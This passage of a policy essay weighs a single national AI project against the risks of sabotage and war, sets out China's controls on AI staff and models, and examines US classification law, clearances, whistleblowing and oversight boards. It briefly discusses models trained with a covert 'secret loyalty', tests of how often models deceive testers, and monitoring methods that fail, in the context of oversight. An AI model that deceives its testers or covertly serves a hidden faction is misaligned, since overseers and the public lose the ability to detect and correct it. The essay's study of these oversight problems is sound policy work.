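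These figures exaggerate the difference. A single project could spread its work over several sites, and separate companies all depend on Taiwanese chips, so a blockade of Taiwan could slow them all at once. But each extra site needs its own guards, shielding and trusted staff, so the project would give up some protection against theft to gain protection against sabotage.

Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that rivals will keep pace with an American project if they can spy on it successfully, and may attack if they can't. The heavy centralisation that strict security requires would also let rivals do more damage with a single strike. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about an AI race in which the countries that were behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict.

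They see three ways a country might race without a serious risk of war. Its rivals could be unaware of what was at stake, but then there would be little reason to race. It could hide its progress, but a large project's construction, electricity use and supply chains are hard to conceal. Or its rivals could believe they had a good chance of winning, but that would require a close race, with no time to spare for safety.

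*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if frontier projects become very resistant to cyberattack and covert sabotage, missiles will be the only remaining way to threaten them, which would be dangerously unstable. On this view, securing a model against spies at SL5 could make war over it more likely.

*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by a researcher at RAND, argues that the theory's basic threat isn't credible, because neither the United States nor China could carry it out effectively without nuclear weapons. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that a state has to see how close its rival is before it can decide whether to attack, and that this is harder than the theory's supporters admit. Strong security would make it harder still, and a rival that can't see inside a closed project may miss a real breakthrough or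 attack because it wrongly believes one has happened.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) replied to the critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, arguing that capable states would probably threaten sabotage whether or not anyone recommended it, and that the right measures could make the situation more stable. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, prefer to make the American AI industry hard to knock out, as nuclear powers did with their weapons in the Cold War. Several companies in different places fit that strategy better than one project on one site.

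Sabotage is a serious objection to a single project, but a state would risk war only if it was convinced that the finished model would leave it defenceless, which is a demanding condition. Most rivals have less drastic options to try first, including distillation, open models and their own research. A state with a spy inside the project also has a reason not to destroy the model, since it would lose the chance to copy it.

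### A matching project in China

China could also respond by setting up its own project. Hadshar and Davidson thought China might centralise faster and more efficiently than the United States, leaving the American lead unchanged or smaller. A Chinese national project would also make stolen weights more useful, because it could pool much of the country's scattered computing power and run more copies of a stolen model than any one Chinese company could.

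*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a formula from nuclear strategy to explain why a rival might not wait. In a nuclear standoff, a first strike makes sense only if the prize is worth more than

V = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

where π is the chance that the strike prevents retaliation, D is the damage from retaliation and I is the cost of acting. With a cost of 10 and damage of 100, the prize has to be worth more than 120 if π is 50 per cent, and more than 1,000 if it is 10 per cent. A country that can surely retaliate can therefore afford to wait. The paper finds no equivalent protection in a race to AGI, because it assumes that the winner would dominate the loser in every field. The loser would also suffer if the winner lost control of its AI.

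Katzke and Futerman start from a similar assumption but reach a more hopeful conclusion. They call the situation a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back as long as the other does. In their illustration, each state gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With those numbers, a state does better by holding back if it sees more than a one in nine chance that the other will too. Even imperfect inspections could give it that much confidence.

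The result depends on the 2. If a state expected 12 points for racing alone, because it was sure it could control the technology, it would race whatever the other side did. In Katzke and Futerman's example, American leaders would go ahead if they saw a 10 per cent chance of losing control of their own AI but a 20 per cent chance that China would build it if they didn't.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that an AI race would also make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to turn into war. Most AI chips come from Taiwan, so such a war could halt both the American and Chinese projects.

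China might not copy the American structure. The Cairo Review lists an American breakthrough among the events that could lead Beijing to take harder measures, if the most capable Chinese companies were then pursuing their own interests. But it expects Beijing to begin with stricter licences, compulsory access for officials and control over computing power, and to seize a company only if those failed.

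### How China controls its AI companies

China already steers its AI companies without owning most of them or merging them. It can, for example, make them register their models and undergo security reviews. The Cairo Review argues that a state takeover could do more harm than good, because a nationalised company that lost its best researchers might fall behind even with privileged access to state computers. It found no evidence that Chinese AI companies are deeply involved in China's military industry, whereas the Pentagon and American intelligence agencies use models from American companies.

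In 2026 Beijing restricted travel by people who know how the models work. Top AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now need official approval before they travel abroad, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026). Some have had to hand their passports to their employers, a practice that began at DeepSeek (The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*). New rules that took effect on 15 September let officials bar people from leaving if they are thought to endanger the country's industrial or technological security (The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026)).

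Two weeks later, the restrictions reached the families of some AI and chip executives, whose spouses and children must now get permission even for short trips, according to *怕都跑去美國？* (黃, 2026), a summary of a Bloomberg report. Travel isn't completely banned, and it is unclear whether the rule applies to every restricted employee's family. Officials plan to restrict more people, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026). The officials' fears grew after the American company Meta bought Manus, a Chinese AI company, for $2 billion, a deal that Beijing later forced Meta to undo.

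Travel limits protect research methods better than they protect model weights. They make it harder for a foreign intelligence service to approach a researcher at a conference, or for a rival company to hire one, but they don't stop anyone from sending a file over the internet. They may also push ambitious engineers to leave early in their careers, before they become important enough to need permission to travel.

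China restricts its researchers but lets its companies give away their models. Most of these companies publish their weights, according to The News International's *China may restrict access to its most advanced AI models* (2026). Nobody needs to steal a published model, so the secrets left to protect are the methods behind it and any better model the company hasn't released.

Beijing has considered ending this openness. In the summer of 2026, the Ministry of Commerce held a month of talks with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to Chinese models. The talks also covered tougher penalties for stealing AI technology, and American models such as Mythos had added to officials' concern (The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026)). The limits could cover both open and closed models, but they might apply only to future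 models or never take effect, according to *China Could Restrict Global Access to Alibaba and ByteDance AI Models* (2026). Moonshot still published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November.

China's example shows that a government with great power over its companies can still decide that it gains more from having the world use their models than from keeping them secret. It also shows that a state can impose strict personnel rules on several private companies at once without combining them into a single project. It is hard to tell whether those rules work, because neither the Chinese government nor foreign intelligence services publish what has leaked.

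An American project could persuade the Chinese government to keep its best weights secret. Countries that now download Chinese models for free would then fall further behind the frontier and have more to gain from stealing an American model. These countries are among the weaker thieves against whom Hadshar and Davidson expected a single project to help most.

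## What classification would change, and what it would cost

A government that controls a frontier model could also classify it, so that only approved people may see the weights and anyone who leaks them may go to prison. Premise 5 holds that control doesn't cause enough harm to cancel the gain in security. One possible harm is stronger attacks, and another is secrecy, because the rules that keep spies away from a model also exclude people who might find its flaws.

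### Why a company's weights are not state secrets

American officials classify most secrets under the White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which still appears to apply. In December 2025, the Congressional Research Service (2025) described it as the guidance that federal agencies follow, and the Information Security Oversight Office published a report that the order requires, the *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025).

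The order sets four conditions for classifying information. An official with the authority to classify must make the decision. The information must fall into one of eight categories, which include weapons systems, intelligence methods and technological matters relating to national security. The official must be able to describe the damage that disclosure could do. And the information must be owned by the government, controlled by it, or produced by or for it. A frontier model could easily meet the first three conditions, but a model that a company trains with its own money for its own customers fails the last. Export controls, which the Commerce Department used against Anthropic in June 2026, have no such condition.

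If a company trains a model for an agency under a contract, officials can classify the model because the company produced it for the government. If the company only gives the agency a copy of a commercial model, officials can probably classify that copy, but the company's original would stay outside the order. Binding security standards are a less clear case. The order defines 47 terms but not "control", so lawyers could argue about whether the power to inspect a server or block a release counts as control. Nationalisation would clearly give the government control, but an official would still have to decide to classify the weights.

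The Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which the classification order leaves untouched, treats nuclear secrets differently. Information about the design of nuclear weapons and the production of their fuel is "Restricted Data", which is secret from the moment somebody creates it, even if that person has never worked for the government. In 1979 the government used the Act to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case after others published similar material, so no appeals court decided whether the Constitution allows such a rule.

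The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 also applies to private work. If publishing a patent application would harm national security, the patent office can order the inventor to keep the invention secret, and the inventor can claim compensation. The Act matters little for weights, which a company has no need to patent. It could cover a training method, but only if the company applied for a patent on it.

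| | Executive Order 13526 | Restricted Data | Patent secrecy order |
|---|---|---|---|
| What makes information secret | An official's decision | Its subject | An order from the patent office |
| Does it cover purely private work? | No | Yes | Yes, if the inventor applies for a patent |
| How long it lasts | 10 years by default, and rarely more than 25 | Until the government declassifies it | One year, renewable |
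| Does it cover a company's weights? | Only if the government owns or controls them, or had them made | No | Very unlikely |

Congress could pass an AI law like the Atomic Energy Act. Arnold's proposal comes close, since it would make the most dangerous models state secrets while companies still owned them. A government that did take over a company wouldn't have to classify everything the company knows. A secrecy law would suit weights better than methods. Nobody arrives at another company's exact weights by accident, but researchers often discover the same method independently, and a university scientist who did so could break the law without knowing it.

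### One model under classification

Suppose an AI company trains a model under a defence contract and officials classify the weights as Top Secret, the highest of the three levels, for information whose disclosure could cause "exceptionally grave damage" to national security. The agency writes a classification guide, which lists the classified facts about the model and the level of each. A narrow guide might cover the weights and a few training methods, while a broad one might cover every test result. Most of the drawbacks of secrecy depend on how broad the guide is.

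Anyone who works with something on the list needs official approval, a signed secrecy agreement and a "need to know". Under the White House order, the executive branch decides who needs to know, and the work must assist an authorised government function. The company can no longer decide on its own to show the weights to a new employee. If the ordinary rules seem too weak, a few senior officials can create a special access programme, with extra restrictions and fewer approved people.

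The researchers can't take secret material home or put it on an ordinary laptop. They work in guarded rooms much like those in the draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, but the government, not the company, judges whether the rooms are good enough.

Classification makes sharing results slower. Anyone who summarises a secret finding must mark the summary secret too. A researcher who wants to warn another company about a flaw has to check the guide, then either remove the secret parts or send the warning only to people with clearances. To limit this burden, the order requires authors to mark which portions of a document are secret and, where practicable, to move a small amount of secret material into an annex so that the rest can circulate.

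It is less clear whether the public could still use the model. The weights would sit on a classified network, and officials would have to rule that the answers leaving it weren't secret. That would be a hard decision, because outsiders could use the answers for distillation. The more likely result is a secret model for the government and a weaker one for everybody else. The company could train the weaker model separately. If it distilled that model from the secret one, officials might decide that the weaker model was secret too.

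The official who classifies the weights must also choose a date or event that ends their secrecy. The default of ten years is far too long for a model that may lose most of its value within seven months. Under the order, officials could instead end the secrecy once anyone can download an equally capable model. But expiry rules don't always work. The Public Interest Declassification Board's *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026) objects that a 7,000-word summary of intelligence given to presidents before the attacks of 11 September 2001 is still classified.

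### Clearance times and foreign staff

Employees of private contractors wait an average of 243 days for a first Top Secret clearance, according to 2026 figures from ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for cleared workers. Starting the case takes 20 days, the investigation 97 and the final decision 126. A Secret clearance, one level lower, takes 197 days. A researcher hired to work on a classified model could still be waiting for clearance when rivals catch up with that model.

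The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) gives a much lower figure of 60 days for Top Secret cases, down from 157, but this covers only the investigation and excludes the slowest tenth of cases. Pending investigations also rose from 98,000 in January to more than 152,000 by the third quarter of the federal fiscal year, so adding thousands of AI staff could lengthen the wait.

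Older figures are less reliable. The GAO, which audits the government for Congress, found that 86 per cent of the timeliness data it analysed were inaccurate, a third of them by 20 per cent or more. Officials have since changed their method.

Some people could start sooner. The Performance Accountability Council estimates that about 80 per cent of the people it vets can begin work after a preliminary decision, though only about half of agencies had supplied data. These decisions rest on partial checks, such as fingerprints and a form that reveals no problems. Such checks may be adequate for ordinary jobs, but they seem inadequate for access to weights that a foreign state might mount a top-priority operation to steal.

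Foreign citizens face a bigger obstacle. Executive Order 12968, issued in 1995, generally limits clearances to American citizens. An agency can give a foreigner with special expertise limited access for a particular project, but only to information that the United States could release to that person's country, and only if investigators can check the previous ten years of the person's life. A British researcher might qualify, but a Chinese citizen almost certainly wouldn't.

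There is no reliable public figure for the share of frontier AI staff who are foreign citizens. The closest measure is old and indirect. MacroPolo, an American think tank, studied researchers who had papers accepted at a leading AI conference in 2022. Of those working at American institutions, about 38 per cent had earned their first degree in China and 37 per cent in the United States. About 63 per cent had therefore earned their first degree abroad, though many of them have probably become citizens since.

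If between a third and two-thirds of that group are now citizens, foreign nationals make up 21 to 42 per cent of the total. In a company with 1,000 technical staff, a citizens-only rule would exclude 210 to 420 people. If 5 per cent of the citizens also failed the vetting or refused it, the company would be unable to use roughly 250 to 450 people on classified work. The estimate is rough, partly because conference authors may differ from company engineers, but the loss would be large under any plausible assumptions.

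A narrow classification guide would exclude far fewer people. RAND's SL3 allows at most 170 people close access to the weights. If only those people needed clearances, the same proportions would exclude about 40 to 75 of them, and the company could move them to other research.

A broad classification guide could also weaken security. Excluded researchers would still remember the methods they had worked on, and some would look for jobs elsewhere. Chinese companies might hire some of the people who best know the methods the guide was meant to keep from China. Vetting would presumably stop some spies, but nobody knows how many, so it is impossible to say which effect would be larger. Restricting access to the weights while leaving most research unclassified would keep much of the benefit and avoid most of this risk.

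### Outside tests and the correction of errors

OpenAI and Anthropic have commissioned METR, an independent research organisation, to evaluate their models. If the weights and test results were classified, METR's staff would need clearances and an official's agreement that they had a need to know. A university scientist who wanted to check the model on the public's behalf would probably not qualify, because that isn't a government function. The organisation running the model would in effect choose who could criticise it.

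The government could keep the weights secret while publishing what it learned about the model's safety. A report can state how often a model deceived its testers without helping anyone copy the model. The classification order supports such publication because it bars officials from classifying information when they have significant doubt about the need, or in order to conceal errors, prevent embarrassment or restrain competition.

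But safety findings can be sensitive too. A description of how to get past a model's safeguards is useful to an attacker, and the order lets officials classify the vulnerabilities and capabilities of systems. An official who wanted to hide an embarrassing failure could usually find a plausible reason to classify it. The rule about doubtful cases also creates no right that a court can enforce. Officials could publish more by separating a finding, such as a safeguard's failure rate, from the instructions for exploiting it, but they would have to commit to this before they knew whether the findings were flattering.

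The government's tests of hacking ability already show the problem on a small scale. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that the tests and the threshold for calling a model "covered" are classified. Hiding the questions makes sense because a developer could otherwise train its model on them, but hiding the threshold is harder to justify. Under the White House's June order, officials share the assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate", so officials decide which outside scientists can check whether the tests measure what they should.

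The government can also keep a document secret before classifying it. In August Constantin reported that the voluntary framework itself was unclassified, although the White House wouldn't publish it. By 30 October officials were withholding a document with the framework's name, partly because, they said, it contained classified information. The classification order lets an agency classify a document after somebody has asked to see it, if a very senior official is personally involved. It is not publicly known whether that happened here.

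Errors may also last longer inside a classified project. If one team finds that a method for monitoring models doesn't work, another team may keep using it because neither is allowed to know what the other does. At a panel in November 2025, members of the Public Interest Declassification Board discussed a related problem in intelligence work, where excessive classification stops agencies from sharing information quickly.

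Companies also hide things from each other. A single project could share a safety finding with all its cleared staff, including people who would otherwise work for competitors and never hear of it. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that it could also apply one set of rules for pausing dangerous work, without fear that a careless American rival would overtake it. Whether errors spread faster or slower would depend on how many internal barriers the project kept, and protection against a state that recruits insiders requires many.

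### Whistleblowing and the OpenAI dismissals

OpenAI announced on 9 October 2026 that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on sensitive information. The three disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI said the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out.

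The public facts don't establish who is right, but they do show that staff at a private company can lose their jobs in a dispute over what they may tell an outside evaluator. In a letter, the three also said they feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. It would therefore be unfair to compare a secretive government with a company assumed to be open.

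Classification would still have changed what happened next. The three could dispute OpenAI's account in public, and journalists could report both sides. If the same information had been classified, telling METR might have been a crime, and the researchers might have needed the government's permission to explain themselves. Government employees and contractors can take classified concerns to the intelligence committees in Congress or to an inspector general, an official who investigates an agency from inside, but they can't legally take them to a newspaper.

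Those official routes may not suit AI. American law protects contractors who report "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", but Hastings-Woodhouse notes that such a danger would be hard to prove when experts disagree about how likely a disaster is. She supports protecting anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely. Congress could extend that protection to private companies, where it would help even if the government never took control.

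### Fewer people who could notice an abuse of power

In an essay for Forethought, Hadshar and Davidson conclude that a single Western project would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power, though they are very uncertain. Besides the loss of competition, they worry that the project would probably work closely with the president's administration, that the rest of the world would have less access to advanced AI, and that there would be fewer independent experts with the skill and motive to expose wrongdoing. Someone in charge could train a model to covertly serve one person or group, a "secret loyalty" that few outsiders could detect.

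Classification would further shrink the group of people who can examine a model. Suppose, with invented figures, that each person in the group has a 2 per cent chance of noticing a secret loyalty and a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking the weights. With 200 people, the chance that at least one notices is about 98 per cent, and the chance of a leak is about 2 per cent. With 20 people, those chances fall to about 33 per cent and 0.2 per cent.

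These figures assume that people notice problems independently, but colleagues often share blind spots. The example still shows why a government can't decide how many people to clear based on the risk of theft alone. It may be sensible to cut the number of people who can copy the weights tenfold, but reckless to cut the number who can test the model by as much. Inspectors can often test a model over a connection that doesn't let them copy the weights.

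Power is already concentrated in a few companies, and a government answers to courts and voters in ways that a company doesn't. Hadshar and Davidson also describe how a single project could give some power away, for example by letting many companies adapt its models and sell access to them. They doubt this would last, because a monopoly can choose to stop offering its models, while a company competing for customers has to offer them to survive. If the project is secret, outsiders may not know that its leaders have kept the best model for themselves.

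### Which safeguards would survive secrecy

Hastings-Woodhouse drew on interviews with experts in AI safety and governance to propose safeguards for a centralised project. Her study largely leaves out the risks of concentrated power. She didn't design the safeguards for a project split into strict compartments, where each group knows only its own part of the work, and some of the safeguards would work better than others in such a project.

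The power to stop a training run should survive classification well, because it doesn't depend on outsiders. In her plan, any technical employee could demand a halt through a designated colleague, who would have no contact with the model so that it couldn't manipulate them. Longer pauses would need approval from more senior people, and finally from a board. A saboteur could misuse this power, but the need for senior approval would limit the damage to a short delay. For urgent warnings, she suggests copying CRITIC, a classified message system that American agencies have used since 1959. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time for critical intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

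Internal audit should also remain possible under classification, since inspectors general already work inside agencies that handle secrets. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a special inspector general for the project, because ordinary government auditors lack the technical knowledge. Existing law lets inspectors general demand records and hear complaints. The Defense Department's inspector general also reports to Congress twice a year, and the public gets an unclassified version. If officials wrote a broad classification guide, that version might contain very little.

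Auditors would need to see every group's work, and so would the separate team that Hastings-Woodhouse wants to estimate the risk of catastrophe. This conflicts with the strictest protection for algorithmic insights, under which nobody may belong to more than one of the most sensitive groups. The project would have to exempt a few auditors, who would then be the most valuable people for a foreign intelligence service to recruit. That risk is worth taking, because auditors who can't compare one group's claims with another's evidence will miss the most important failures. The auditors could inspect in pairs, without permission to copy weights.

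Only part of the dissent channel would still work. Hastings-Woodhouse wants a process that resolves disputes instead of just recording them, modelled on one at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. A panel of three technical experts, ideally from outside the employee's chain of command, hears the case. The employee can stay anonymous by having a representative speak for them, and can appeal. In a secret group of a dozen people, however, managers could easily guess who had complained. The panel members would also need access to that group's work, so the project would have to approve them in advance.

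The board is the most important safeguard and the easiest to weaken. Hastings-Woodhouse wants Congress to give a board of civilian technical experts the legal authority to approve or block the training of larger models and their use inside the project. The riskiest decisions would need more than a simple majority. The closest parallel she finds is the five-member commission that heads the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and makes binding policy on reactor safety. The safety board for American nuclear weapons facilities has less power, because the Energy Department must respond to its recommendations but can reject them.

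A board can't block what it doesn't know about, and the classification order shows how officials can limit what overseers see. For an especially sensitive special access programme, an agency head may give access to only one person from the Information Security Oversight Office. Congress would have to guarantee the board's access by law and have its members cleared before the project needed them. Otherwise, even a board with binding authority could spend its first eight months waiting for clearances while the project trained its first model.

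The loss of whistleblowers would matter most if the project ignored the board, because nobody outside would know. Congress could reduce this danger by requiring the board to publish the result of every vote and the number of formal objections from staff, without describing the model. Foreign spies would learn a little about the project's pace from this information, but they could not build a model from it.
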